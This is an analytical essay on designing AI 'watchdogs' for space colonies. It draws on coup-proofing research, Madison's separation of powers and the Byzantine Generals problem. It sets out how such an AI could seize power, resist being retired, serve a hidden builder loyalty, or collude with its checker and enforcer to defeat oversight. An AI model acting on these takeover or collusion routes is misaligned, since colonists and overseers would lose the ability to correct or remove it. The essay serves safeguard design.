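Some of the damage outlasted the empire. In the 2017 draft, each additional year under a connected governor before 1930 lowered a country's tax revenue in 2010 by about 0.7% of its national income. Years under connected governors after the reform had no such effect. *The colonial origins of fiscal capacity* (Xu 2019) again found that countries that had more patronage governors are worse at raising taxes today, mainly the indirect taxes those governors controlled.

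The incentives in this story mostly don't apply to a watchdog, which has no salary and no prospect of a posting nearer Earth. The effect on selection still applies. Xu found evidence that ministers who favoured their friends screened less for ability, and the people choosing a watchdog's design could make the same mistake if a friend's company had built one of the candidates. The long-term harm applies too, since a colony might keep the rules imposed by a captured watchdog long after somebody had repaired the watchdog.

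Most encouragingly, reforming how London chose governors was enough to remove the measurable harm from favouritism, even though London was still far away after 1930 and still relied on what governors told it. The builders of watchdogs could likewise let people with no stake in the result choose the design. But the harm was limited even before the reform. Favouritism reduced revenue by 4% when London could still recall governors, so we can infer little from that figure about what an official whom nobody could recall might do.

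### A guard strong enough to rule

A watchdog powerful enough to make a faction supreme could also take power for itself. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) describes the same problem with armies as one of the oldest in government: an army strong enough to protect a ruler is strong enough to overthrow one. Between 1945 and 2002, coups caused more than two-thirds of unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships.

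McMahon and Slantchev argue that the dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a general who seizes power must then face the ruler's enemies. In their model, the general's strength is M, the ruler's own guard has a strength of 1, and the outside threat has a strength of T. The stronger side is more likely to win, so that the general beats the ruler with probability M/(M + 1) and the threat with probability M/(M + T). Ruling is worth 1 to the general, serving loyally is worth b, and attempting a coup costs c. The general needs to survive the threat to enjoy either position. Loyalty is therefore worth bM/(M + T), a coup is worth M/(M + 1) × M/(M + T) − c, and the general stays loyal if

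T ≥ (M/c) × [M/(M + 1) − b − c].

Take a general with a strength of 4, for whom serving is worth 0.5 and a coup costs 0.1. The formula puts the dividing line at a threat of 8:

| Strength of the threat | Chance that the general defeats it | Value of staying loyal | Value of a coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 33% | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 16 | 20% | 0.10 | 0.06 |

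A serious threat keeps the general loyal because the throne isn't worth much to someone who will probably lose it to an invader. McMahon and Slantchev show that the ruler can always prevent a coup if everyone knows how large the threat is. The ruler appoints the ablest general available, preferably from a group that already does well under the regime, and provides only as many troops as that general can command without being tempted to seize power. The army may then be too weak to meet the threat. Against a threat of 2, for example, the general in the table would stay loyal only with a strength of about 2.2 or less.

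The dilemma returns if only the general knows how large the threat is. Suppose the ruler expects a threat of 16 and builds an army of strength 4. If the threat turns out to be 2, the general will revolt. If the ruler instead builds an army of strength 2.2 to avoid a revolt, and the threat really is 16, the chance of defeating it falls from 20% to about 12%.

Besley and Robinson (2010), in *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes*, studied the same problem as part of their work on how states establish a monopoly of violence. According to Amegashie's (2014) summary in *Regime Spoiler or Regime Pawn*, they conclude that a ruler who can credibly commit to future pay should give the army an efficiency wage, one generous enough that soldiers would not want to risk losing it, while a ruler who cannot should keep the army small. McMahon and Slantchev object that coups never happen in this model, so it cannot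 explain why they happen in reality.

None of these solutions suits a watchdog. Keeping it small would remove the decisive advantage it is supposed to have, and a promise of future pay means little to a guard that could take the money today. A common enemy is also unlikely to keep it loyal. When the guard is far stronger than the ruler, the condition simplifies, and the guard stays loyal only if the threat is at least (1 − b)/c − 1 times as strong as the guard. With the values in the table, the threat must be at least four times as strong, and if a coup costs only 0.01, at least 49 times. The proposal requires that nothing in the colony be nearly as strong as the watchdog, and if star systems are easy to defend, nothing outside is likely to threaten it either.

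The watchdog would also know more than anyone else about the dangers it guards against. The colonists might accept a very powerful watchdog because they fear vacuum decay. If vacuum decay is impossible, the watchdog will probably be the first to know, and it would then have the least reason to stay loyal because it would have no enemy to guard against.

*A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, a paper from America's National Bureau of Economic Research, finds that armies overthrow new democracies largely because they expect the government to cut their power later. The most vulnerable governments are too weak to reform the army at once and cannot credibly promise never to do so. A watchdog that cared about its own position would have the same reason to act against the colonists before they found a way to retire it.

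All of this assumes that the guard wants to rule. McMahon and Slantchev ensure this by requiring b + c to be less than 1 for every general, because otherwise the general would always be loyal and there would be no dilemma to study. A watchdog that wanted only to carry out its mandate would value serving at least as much as ruling, so the dilemma would disappear however strong the watchdog was. Human rulers cannot design their generals' ambitions, but a watchdog's makers would at least be trying to design the watchdog's, and whether the dilemma arises depends on whether they succeed.

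### A tyranny that nobody can overthrow

The worst local result of capture would be a permanent tyranny by one person, a small group or the watchdog itself. Such a tyranny might never harm another colony.

Tyrants on Earth have had to rely on other people. Amegashie points out that an army unwilling to stage a coup may still refuse to save the ruler from a revolt. In Egypt in 2011, the army would probably not have removed President Hosni Mubarak on its own, but when millions rose against him, it chose not to use force, and he had to step down. During Ukraine's Orange Revolution in 2004, senior intelligence officials warned that the army and security services would defend civilians if the interior ministry sent troops into Kyiv.

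A tyrant who controlled a colony's watchdog would not need human soldiers, who might refuse orders. Will MacAskill warns in *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* that an entire army and economy could in principle be loyal to one person, and that human labour will soon be worthless once AI can do it all. A general strike would then put no pressure on the tyrant.

Old age also brings tyrannies down. In 2011, Zimbabwe's ruling party wanted an early election because Robert Mugabe, at 87, was losing strength and had no successor who could unite its factions. A digital ruler would not have this weakness, and a human one might leave the colony to a watchdog with instructions never to change anything. A dictatorship with a 5% chance of falling each year has an even chance of lasting about 14 years. If the yearly chance is one in a million, it has an even chance of lasting almost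 700,000 years.

The colonists could neither leave without the watchdog's permission nor count on a rescue from another star.

A watchdog could protect a tyrant even without being captured. The code in Forethought's proposal forbids astronomical suffering, but an ordinary police state may cause far less than that. Rebels who wanted to overthrow it might need weapons factories or a powerful AI, which a loyal watchdog would be looking for. The watchdog would stop the rebels to protect the other colonies, and the tyrant would stay in power.

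Neyman would have the AI on Earth prevent entrenched, AI-enforced authoritarianism. Giving every colony's watchdog the same duty would extend this protection to the colonies, but each watchdog would then have to decide which governments were too authoritarian to stay in power. A faction that captured the people who interpret that duty could use the watchdog to remove its opponents' government by force, while the watchdog believed it was defending freedom.

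## Dividing the powers of a single watchdog

A watchdog that decides which governments are too authoritarian, rules on whether its mandate lets it remove them, and then removes them by force does the work of a police force, a court and an army. Its builders could give those jobs to separate AIs. In July 2025, Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* briefly sketched such a division, modelled on the three branches of the American federal government. One system would decide how to keep the peace, another would verify that the plan was within the AI's mandate, and a third would carry it out. We can call them the planner, the checker and the enforcer.

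Neyman also considered dividing the work by type of threat. One system might protect against biological attacks, another might stop anyone from deploying unsafe AI, and another might negotiate between countries to prevent war. Each would need only the tools for its own job, so the system that looks for dangerous viruses would have no missiles. But each would still plan, approve and carry out its own actions, so a corrupt one could do harm without the others' help. Two systems would also have a reason to act on some threats, such as a rogue AI designing a virus, and each might leave it to the other.

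### One suspected violation

Suppose a shipyard at the edge of a star system is secretly preparing to launch a probe without a watchdog, which the universal code forbids. The planner notices that the yard has bought far more fuel than its declared voyages need. It concludes that the launch is 40 days away and proposes disabling the probe's engines. The checker confirms that the code forbids the launch and that no milder measure would prevent it. The enforcer then sends drones to cut the fuel lines.

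Each system could fail silently or actively:

| System | Silent failure | Active failure |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | It overlooks the fuel purchases | It invents the purchases to ruin the yard's owner |
| Checker | It rejects the plan by mistake | It approves a plan to blow up the yard with the crew inside |
| Enforcer | It never sends the drones | It attacks the yard without an approved plan |

The probe can leave if the planner, the checker or the enforcer silently fails to act. The planner's failure is the hardest to notice because the checker reviews only what the planner sends it, so if the planner proposes nothing, neither the checker nor the enforcer has anything to do. The checker also depends on the planner for its facts. If the planner gave it forged fuel records, the checker could apply the law correctly to those records and an innocent owner would still lose a ship. To check the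 planner independently, it would need its own telescopes and the right to open a case itself.

The enforcer's active failure is the most dangerous, since it already has the drones and needs nobody's help to use them.

### The means and the motive to resist

Critics of the proposed American constitution complained that it mixed the powers of the three branches. James Madison replied in *The Federalist 47* that tyranny comes from gathering all the powers in the same hands. He argued that one branch may safely share in another's work, as when a president vetoes a bill, so long as it doesn't hold all of the other's power.

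Madison argued in *The Federalist 51* (1788) that preserving a division of powers takes more than writing it down. Each branch needs "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and no control over their pay. For a watchdog, this would mean that different teams build the planner, the checker and the enforcer, and that each has its own supply of energy and computing power. If the enforcer ran the only power station, it could switch off a checker that rejected plans it favoured.

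Madison's main safeguard was to give the officials of each branch both the constitutional means and the personal motives to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. A senator defends the Senate's powers partly because the senator's own importance depends on them.

Neyman's checker can reject a plan but cannot stop an enforcer that ignores the rejection. Its motive is also uncertain, because an AI that wanted only to prevent catastrophes might not mind the enforcer taking over the checker's work if that meant fewer catastrophes. Its builders could train it to care about keeping the watchdog within its mandate, or even about keeping its own office. But a faction can bribe or threaten an AI that values its office, and such an AI may resist lawful attempts to retire it. Madison could take ambition for granted and use it, whereas the builders of a watchdog would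 have to decide whether to create it.

One passage in the essay gives a reason to distrust watchdogs of any kind. Madison considered protecting minorities by setting up a power independent of society, such as a hereditary ruler. He thought this protection was precarious because such a power might side with an unjust majority or turn against both the majority and the minority. He preferred a society with so many different interests that an oppressive majority would rarely form. A watchdog with a decisive advantage is the kind of independent power he distrusted, and dividing it into three does not make it depend on the colonists.

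### When division makes matters worse

Economists later identified when Madison's remedy works. *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini 1997) concluded that separating the executive from the legislature protects voters only with appropriate checks and balances, meaning that the two bodies have conflicting interests and must both agree on policy. An earlier version, *Separation of powers and accountability* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini 1997), warned that a badly designed division can hurt voters by creating a "common pool" problem, in which several officials draw on the same resources and none bears the full cost.

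In an invented example, citizens earn 100 a year and want public services that cost 50. A single ruler can take a modest sum every year and keep winning elections, or seize the whole 100 once and lose office. If the ruler values a steady income at ten times its yearly amount, the voters must tolerate a theft of 10 a year, because with any less the ruler would gain more by seizing everything.

Now suppose that two officials can each tax and spend without the other's consent. If each normally takes r, either could seize the remaining 100 − r, so each settles for r only if

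10r ≥ 100 − r.

This requires r to be at least 9.1. The voters now lose 18.2 a year, nearly twice as much as under one ruler.

Voters do better if one official sets the total tax and another decides how to spend it. The tax-setter gains nothing from a higher tax, because the spender would control the extra money, so a small salary of, say, 1 is enough to keep the tax-setter loyal. The spender can steal at most the approved budget of about 50 + r, and so settles for r if 10r ≥ 50 + r. The smallest such r is about 5.6, which, with the tax-setter's salary, brings the voters' loss to about 6.6 a year. But if the two officials secretly agree to tax everything and share it, the result is the same as under a single ruler.

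Dividing a watchdog by type of threat resembles the version with two independent spenders. The system for biological threats could demand to inspect every laboratory, and the system for unsafe AI every data centre. Neither would account for the burden the other already placed on the colonists. Dividing it into planner, checker and enforcer is better, because an attack is supposed to need all three. But if all three have the same goal, their interests don't conflict. The builders might create a conflict by training the planner to find dangers and the checker to find faults in the planner's proposals. A checker trained too hard to find faults would reject nearly every proposal.

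Persson and colleagues also found that separation can draw out information that officials have and voters lack. A checker that wanted to expose the planner's mistakes might tell the colonists about forged evidence that they could never have discovered themselves. But the colonists could do less with the information than voters can. The whole argument assumes that voters can dismiss officials who steal too much, and colonists cannot dismiss a watchdog that refuses to go.

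Even well-designed checks have drawbacks. The model in *Comparative Politics and Public Finance* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 1997) predicts that parliamentary systems, which separate powers less clearly than presidential ones, will waste more money but come closer to providing enough public goods. Preventing catastrophes is also a public good, and a divided watchdog might provide too little of it. Checks can also make officials cheaper to bribe. An official who takes 10 a year from an office will not risk losing it for a single payment of 20, but might if checks have reduced that 10 to 1.

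### The price of a veto

Suppose that the planner, the checker and the enforcer each examine the evidence for themselves, and that each is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. If all three must agree before the watchdog acts, it acts wrongly only when all three are mistaken, and the chance of this is 0.01³, or one in a million. But a mistake by any one of them is enough to block a necessary action, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. If two votes out of three are enough, the chance of an error is

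3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³,

or about 0.03% in either direction.

Three per cent may sound tolerable, but it matters a great deal how many dangerous projects there are. Suppose that the three systems review a million suspicious projects, of which 1,000 are really dangerous:

| Votes needed to stop a project | Harmless projects stopped | Dangerous projects missed |
|---|---|---|
| One | About 29,700 | 0.001 |
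| Two | About 298 | 0.3 |
| Three | About 1 | 30 |

On these figures, requiring all three votes to stop a project is best only if missing a dangerous project is less than about 10 times as bad as stopping a harmless one. If missing one is more than about 99,000 times as bad, a single vote should be enough. Between those values, the best rule is two out of three.

Failing to act is the worse error when the threat is vacuum decay. Stopping a harmless physics experiment wastes some researchers' time, but missing a real trigger could destroy every colony within reach, which is far more than 99,000 times as bad. In a dispute over who owns an asteroid, wrongful force is worse, because the rightful owner can still get the asteroid back a few years late if the watchdog hesitates, but the people killed if it wrongly destroys a settlement there can't be brought back.

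The rule should therefore depend on what the watchdog proposes to do as well as on the threat. Watching a suspicious shipyard does its owners little harm, so one system could reasonably order it alone. One vote might be enough to halt the work for a few days. Destroying the yard or punishing its owners should require all three votes, because the halt will already have removed the immediate danger and waiting longer would do little harm.

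A temporary halt helps only if the systems learn something new during it. Suppose that one vote halts a project, and the halt ends after a week unless two systems vote to extend it. If they repeat their original votes, a dangerous project still has a 0.03% chance of going ahead, the same as if two votes had been required from the start. But if they use the week to inspect the site, and each then errs independently in only one case in 1,000, the chance falls to about four in a million. About 3% of harmless projects would lose a week, and hardly any would lose more.

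These error rates are still far above the earlier target of at most one missed attempt in 100 billion. To meet it with members that each err 1% of the time, a watchdog would need six members, each able to stop a project alone. It would then also stop nearly 6% of harmless projects.

The calculation changes if a faction captures one of the systems. If all three must agree to stop a project, the faction can protect its own weapon by capturing any one of them. If one vote is enough, it can use the captured system to stop its rivals' work. The two-out-of-three rule is safer against capture because the faction would need two systems to do either. Madison had similar doubts about giving the president an absolute veto over legislation. He feared that presidents might not use it firmly enough on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. He suggested instead connecting the president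 with the weaker house of the legislature, so that this house would support the president's constitutional rights.

### Rival armed forces

Human rulers have long tried to protect themselves by dividing their armed forces. They set up presidential guards, militarised police or militias outside the army's chain of command, hoping these will fight any soldiers who attempt a coup. The political scientist Erica De Bruin calls this counterbalancing, and De Bruin's book *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) examines whether it works. The book draws on more than 2,200 documents and other sources to track the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years, as De Bruin explained in *6+1 Questions* (2021).

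Coups against rulers with rival forces were less likely to succeed. But the rival forces did not deter soldiers from trying, as De Bruin stressed in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, and they made an attempt more likely to grow into a civil war. The risk of a coup attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new force. De Bruin thinks resentment within the army explains this, but could not rule out that rulers create new forces because they already expect a coup. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* reports that the increase came from new militias and intelligence services, and that new presidential guards and militarised police had no significant effect.

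The net benefit depends on the size of these effects. Suppose a ruler faces a 4% chance of a coup attempt each year and half of all attempts succeed, so the ruler has a 2% chance of losing power. A rival force cuts the success rate to 30% but raises the chance of an attempt to 5%. The ruler's risk falls to 1.5%, but if the share of attempts that become civil wars also rises from 5% to 20%, the country's risk of civil war rises from 0.2% a year to 1%. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963, but its 1965 coup led to a civil war.

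Other researchers have found different patterns. In *Coup-proofing*, Jin reviews the evidence and reports that Powell (2012) found no significant effect of the number of ground combat organisations on coups, although paramilitary forces made both attempts and successes less likely. Böhmelt and Pilster (2015) found that the risk rose once a country had more than about two equally strong military organisations. Jerg Gutmann's own research left him unimpressed by counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups, and he wanted to see whether De Bruin's results on coup success would hold with other measures. The evidence that rival forces help to defeat coups is reasonable but not settled, and nobody seems to have shown that having more of them is always better.

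De Bruin's explanation of why rival forces resist coups is especially relevant to a divided watchdog. Plotters have trouble coordinating because the commanders of separate forces rarely meet and would attract suspicion if they did. They also have a commitment problem, because a presidential guard has good reason to fear that the new regime will disband it, and the plotters cannot believably promise to keep it. De Bruin examined sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed, and found that the commitment problem mattered much more.

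AIs might solve both problems. The planner, the checker and the enforcer would be in constant contact, because every case passes through all three. If they could inspect one another's programs, they might also be able to make promises that generals cannot, such as a binding agreement to share power after overthrowing the colony's government. To prevent such a deal, their builders would have to keep them from inspecting one another this closely, but that would make it harder for an honest system to discover that another had gone bad.

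*Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) starts from the problem that a dictator who breaks up an existing force risks retaliation from it, and argues that timing is essential. A watchdog's builders would have an advantage over human rulers because they could divide its powers before launch, when there was no undivided watchdog to retaliate.

### The system that holds the weapons

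The one-in-a-million figure assumed that the watchdog cannot act unless all three systems agree, but in Neyman's sketch, nothing prevents the enforcer from acting alone. Suppose the planner and the checker each err 1% of the time, and the enforcer has a 1% chance of attacking without approval. The chance that the planner and the checker err together is 0.01%, which brings the total chance of wrongful force to about 1.01%. Dividing the watchdog has achieved almost nothing, because one AI with all the powers and the same 1% chance of going bad would be just as safe.

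Sudan's dictator Omar al-Bashir relied on a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, to deter the army from staging a coup, according to the political scientist Brandon Bolte. Al-Bashir gave the group weapons and money and removed it from the intelligence service's command. In 2019 it joined the army in overthrowing him. The commanders of the two forces later fell out over how to merge the group into the army, and in April 2023 it attacked the capital.

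Matthews (2023) notes in *Sudan’s Junta Chief Survived the Coup, but Can He Win the War?* that the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) captured the state broadcaster and assaulted the presidential palace, but failed to capture the army's commander. Most forces that guard against coups are too lightly armed to fight on after such a failure, but the RSF had about 100,000 troops and bases throughout the country. Hendawi (2026) reported in *Sudan war grinds on with RSF seeking to stretch SAF's resources thin* that the RSF and the army were still at war in late November 2026.

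Bolte argues that militias know the state may get rid of them once it no longer needs them, so they use any period of weakness to gather strength. The Rapid Support Forces resisted joining the army because they would have lost their independence. An enforcer that valued its own position might similarly resist any plan to disarm it.

An obvious precaution is to lock the drones' weapons so that they fire only with codes from both the planner and the checker, much as some missile crews need two officers to turn their keys. If the enforcer also used its own judgement, all three systems would have to fail before force was used wrongly. If it obeyed every approved order, the chance of wrongful force would be 0.01%. But a superintelligent enforcer with access to factories could build drones without locks. A safer enforcer would be a collection of simple machines that can carry out approved orders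 but cannot plan or manufacture anything. Whoever builds and repairs those machines could still leave out the locks.

Madison expected the legislature to be naturally the strongest branch in a republic, so he recommended dividing it into two houses with different methods of election and different principles of action. Builders could similarly divide the enforcer, so that no single system held enough weapons to defeat the others.

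This would limit how strong the watchdog could be. If no enforcer may be stronger than all the colonists combined, three enforcers together can be at most three times as strong as the colonists. A three-to-one advantage might win a war, but it is far from the overwhelming advantage that would make fighting pointless. Alternatively, each enforcer could be far stronger than the colonists, and the other two would be relied on to stop it. The colonists would then be bystanders in any fight, and De Bruin's findings on civil war suggest that such a fight could be very destructive.

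### Three copies of one mind

Training one AI and using copies of it as planner, checker and enforcer would be cheapest. But if the copies make exactly the same mistakes, the voting rule makes no difference. The watchdog acts wrongly 1% of the time and fails to act 1% of the time, whether it needs one vote or three.

AIs that are similar but not identical also share many errors, which makes a veto much less effective at preventing wrongful force but almost as likely to block a necessary action. Suppose that one in ten of each system's errors is common to all three systems and the rest are independent. When all three must agree, the chance of wrongful force rises from one in a million to about one in a thousand, while the chance of blocking a necessary action falls only from 3.0% to 2.8%. With two votes out of three, the chance of an error in either direction rises from 0.03% to about 0.12%.

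Giving the copies different jobs and different evidence would help them catch accidental mistakes. For example, having looked at the shipyard through another telescope, the checker might notice that the planner had misread a fuel record. But the checker would be far less likely to object to a goal they shared. If the original AI was secretly loyal to its builder, the planner would propose whatever served the builder, the checker would approve it and the enforcer would carry it out.

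## Watchdogs that check one another

Splitting a watchdog into a planner, a checker and an enforcer still leaves a colony with only one watchdog. A colony could instead have several complete watchdogs, each with its own telescopes, judgement and weapons, so that the rest could stop any one that went bad. Watchdogs in neighbouring star systems could also monitor one another. Since each watchdog installs the one in the next colony, it could refuse to launch any that it did not trust.

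### Two watchdogs and no referee

Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* includes a version with two watchdogs, in case the United States and China cannot build one that both trust. The Chinese watchdog would oversee the United States and its allies, and the American watchdog would oversee the rest of the world. The advantage is that neither country's overseer would be inclined to excuse its conduct. But suppose China prepares to invade Taiwan, the American watchdog tries to prevent the invasion, and the Chinese watchdog tries to stop the American one. Neyman leaves open who would settle the dispute.

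Neyman likens this to the question of who interprets a single watchdog's mandate, but this problem is harder. A single loyal watchdog obeys the interpreters, whereas a ruling on Taiwan would have to bind two armed watchdogs, one of which would disagree with it. A simple voting rule doesn't help. If each watchdog may act alone, the two will fight, and if both must agree before either acts, China can invade whenever the Chinese watchdog takes its side.

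Negotiators could settle foreseeable disputes beforehand, and Neyman reluctantly suggests that an explicit exception for Taiwan might be needed to get China's agreement. Two factions founding a colony could strike similar bargains, though they could not foresee every dispute of the next million years. They might add a third watchdog to break ties, but a faction that already had one watchdog on its side would then need to capture only one more.

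### Agreement in spite of a liar

A vote among three watchdogs works only if they all count the same votes. Suppose one sound watchdog wants to attack a weapons factory and another wants to wait. The corrupt third watchdog tells the first that it votes to attack and the second that it votes to wait. Each sound watchdog now believes the majority agrees with it, so one attacks alone and may lose.

Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), worked out how many members a group needs to prevent this. They imagined generals camped around an enemy city, who must agree on a plan but can communicate only by messenger. Some of the generals are traitors, who may send different messages to different colleagues. Whenever one general sends a message to the others, two conditions must hold:

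1. All the loyal recipients act on the same message.
2. If the sender is loyal, they act on the message it sent.

If every general's vote reaches the others in this way, they all count the same votes.

Three members cannot manage this if one is corrupt. Call the watchdogs A, B and C, and let A tell the others either "attack" or "wait". Suppose A tells B to attack, but C tells B that A said "wait". B knows somebody is lying but not who. If C is the liar, A is sound, and the second condition requires B to attack. B would see the same messages if A were the liar, so it must attack in that case too. By the same reasoning, C must wait if A tells it to wait, whatever B reports. A corrupt A can therefore make the two sound watchdogs act differently by telling B to attack and C to wait. Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments like this often go wrong in their field, but they cite a rigorous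 proof of the result.

A fourth watchdog, D, solves the problem. A sends its message to the other three, each of them tells the other two what it heard, and each follows the majority of the three messages it has received. If A is sound and says "attack", and D is corrupt, B has "attack" from A, "attack" from C and perhaps a lie from D, so it attacks. C does the same. If A is corrupt, it might say "attack" to B and C and "wait" to D. B, C and D honestly pass on what they heard, so each has two "attack" messages and one "wait", and all three attack.

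In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to withstand f traitors. Six could not withstand two, for example, because three generals could then each play the parts of two of the six and so withstand one traitor, which is impossible. The number of messages grows quickly:

| Corrupt watchdogs | Members needed | Messages needed to settle one report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 | 156 |
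| 3 | 10 | 3,609 |

Lamport and colleagues showed that rough agreement requires as many members as exact agreement, even if the generals need only attack within ten minutes of one another. Signed messages make the problem easier. If nobody can forge a loyal member's signature, the loyal members can agree no matter how many traitors there are. For example, B and C could compare the two orders that A had signed, see that A was corrupt, and both follow a rule agreed beforehand, such as waiting.

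An agreement does not bind a corrupt watchdog, so the others still have to overpower it. If one of four equal watchdogs turned traitor, the others would outnumber it three to one, but they have to stay roughly equal. If one watchdog's industry doubles every ten years and the others' every eleven, it will be as strong as the other three combined after about 174 years. Each watchdog would therefore have to audit the other watchdogs' factories as well as the colonists'.

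The guarantee also fails if too many members are corrupt, as they will be if they all share a flaw. Suppose each watchdog has an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw. A group of four fails if two or more are flawed, and the chance of that is about 0.06%. A group of seven fails only if three or more are flawed, which lowers the chance to about 0.003%. But if a tenth of that 1% risk comes from a flaw shared by every design, the figures become about 0.15% and 0.10%, and adding members cannot reduce the risk below 0.1%.

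Agreement also doesn't make a decision right. Lamport and colleagues point out that their method can only ensure that all the sound members use the same information. Four sound watchdogs will agree to destroy a harmless factory if a faction causes a telescope they all rely on to give a false reading. The method also counts a member as loyal if it follows the procedure correctly, even if its goals are faulty.

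### Neighbours ten light-years away

Watchdogs around other stars would be harder for a local faction to capture, and a single local disaster could not destroy them all. But they would learn about everything late. Suppose that the watchdog of colony A goes bad and begins to build weapons, and that colony B is ten light-years away and has ships that travel at a quarter of the speed of light:

| Year | What happens |
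|---|---|
| 0 | A's watchdog begins to arm |
| 10 | B sees it and sends a fleet at once |
| 50 | The fleet reaches A |
| 60 | B learns whether the fleet won |

If A's industry doubles every five years, B's fleet will meet an enemy about a thousand times larger than the one B saw at launch. B could send a fleet large enough to allow for this, but it would have to guess how fast A was growing.

B would also be wise to consult other colonies before starting a war. Suppose four neighbours use the method for withstanding one traitor, and messages between them take ten years. Each has to send its own report and then relay the others' reports, so they need 20 years to agree. The fleet would leave in year 30 and arrive in year 70.

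B has more time to defend itself than to rescue A's colonists. How much time depends on the speed of whatever A sends:

| Speed of the threat | When it reaches B | Warning after B sees it leave |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | Year 100 | 90 years |
| 50% | Year 20 | 10 years |
| 90% | Year 11.1 | 13 months |
| 99% | Year 10.1 | 37 days |
| Light speed | Year 10 | None |

In a follow-up to *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, Stone suggests some defences against the slower threats, though none would help against vacuum decay. Colonies might surround themselves with debris that would destroy anything arriving at close to light speed, and install equipment to repel strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Self-replicating warships might be fairly easy to fight off unless someone released them in an uninhabited region,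 where they could multiply first.

Neighbours could still prevent such an act if they saw the preparations early enough. In the example, B's fleet arrives 50 years after the work starts, so B can stop a project that takes 60 years but not one that takes 40. Stone thinks triggering vacuum decay would require at least the energy of a star, and B might notice a machine that collected so much. But the Higgs route that Binder considers needs less than a kilojoule, if anyone can find a way to arrange the particles, and a laboratory doing that could look like any other from ten light-years away.

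### Whether distance makes order impossible

The best-known argument that no government could keep order between the stars comes from the writer Phil Torres, in the journal *Futures* and a 2018 article for Nautilus. Torres starts from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people who cannot trust one another need a Leviathan, a ruler with a monopoly on force. Torres doubts that a cosmic Leviathan could act in time, because a ship travelling at a quarter of light speed would take about 80 years to reach Gliese 581, a star 20 light-years away. Torres compares this to living in a town where the police take three weeks to respond to a robbery, so you might as well have none.

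Torres expects settlers to evolve and modify themselves into species that barely understand one another. Each colony would arm itself because it could not be sure its neighbours were peaceful, and the neighbours would see its weapons as a threat and arm in turn. Fear of retaliation would not keep the peace. With billions of possible culprits, a victim might not know who had attacked it, and some weapons could leave nobody alive to retaliate.

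The blog post *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) reduces the argument to two premises: avoiding a catastrophic war in space requires an interstellar Leviathan, and nobody can build one. It notes that these premises show only that such a war is possible, and objects that isolation should make war less likely. Colonies that don't share resources and rarely communicate have little to fight over and little reason to care what their neighbours are doing 200 light-years away. This is a good reply to worries about conquest, but a poor one if the neighbours might trigger vacuum decay, because their experiments would then matter to every colony, however distant.

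Forethought's proposal answers Torres's argument by putting a small Leviathan in every system. But nobody rules over the watchdogs, so the argument also applies between them. A watchdog that is sound today cannot be sure that its neighbour is, and its information about the neighbour is ten years old. If it builds weapons in case the neighbour has gone bad, the neighbour will have reason to suspect it too. Watchdogs that began with the same code should find this mutual suspicion easier to avoid than Torres's alien species would, at least until they diverge.

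In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2018), the astronomer Milan Ćirković rejects almost all of Torres's argument. He claims that delays of years or decades are comparable to those that ancient empires coped with, especially if people live much longer, and that only delays of thousands of years or more would have the effects Torres fears. The comparison with empires is hard to reconcile with Kevin Kohler's figure of about three months for the delays that past empires survived, since a ten-year delay is 40 times as long.

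Longer lives would help somewhat. A ten-year delay is 0.5% of a 2,000-year career, the same share as three months of a 50-year one. But a governor's patience is less important than how much can happen before an order arrives. A rebellion that takes a year to succeed will be over long before news of it has travelled ten light-years. In a colony of fast-thinking AIs, even a delay of a few months might be too long.

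Ćirković is more persuasive about war. Beings not shaped by natural selection need not be aggressive or territorial, and this should be especially true of watchdogs. Interstellar invaders would also face overwhelming disadvantages in reconnaissance, supply and the concentration of forces. If the defenders seemed likely to lose, they could destroy whatever the invaders had come for, and the invaders could get the same resources more easily from billions of undefended stars.

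Ćirković also calculates that scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take the entire mass-energy of more than 3,000 Suns, so he dismisses galaxy-destroying weapons as unreasonable speculation. That calculation does not apply to vacuum decay, which would supply its own energy once it began. Ćirković regards vacuum decay as too improbable to worry about, citing a rule that man-made risks are acceptable if they are smaller than the chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, about one in 100 million a year. This rule may be sensible for one planet, but if each of 100 million colonies ran the same risk of destroying all the others, we should expect about one such catastrophe a year.

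One of Ćirković's arguments against invasion is that a movement that wanted to spread a harmful ideology would need fewer resources to transmit it by radio, perhaps as self-reproducing software, than to send an army. A rogue watchdog could likewise attack its neighbours with messages. To check on one another, watchdogs must read what their neighbours send, and the more detail they ask for, the more opportunities a rogue has to deceive or corrupt them.

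### The dilemma of force

Suppose B's watchdog is certain that A's has gone bad. If star systems are much easier to hold than to conquer, B cannot remove it. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* points out that in this case, whoever holds star systems first could keep them indefinitely. That would include a rogue watchdog. If star systems are easy to conquer, B can remove A's watchdog, but a rogue watchdog could also destroy B.

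The dilemma is less strict than it sounds, because the defender's advantage is a matter of degree, as Stone notes. Let D be the number of times stronger than the defender an attacker must be in order to win, and suppose that the rogue and each of five neighbours are equally strong:

| Defender's advantage (D) | Can the rogue conquer one neighbour? | Can five neighbours together remove the rogue? |
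|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes |
| 100 | No | No |

Mutual checks work best when D is between 1 and the number of neighbours willing to fight. No watchdog can then conquer another alone, but together they can remove one. They could also remove a sound watchdog if enough of them were corrupt or mistaken, so they would need the same sort of safeguards as a group within one colony.

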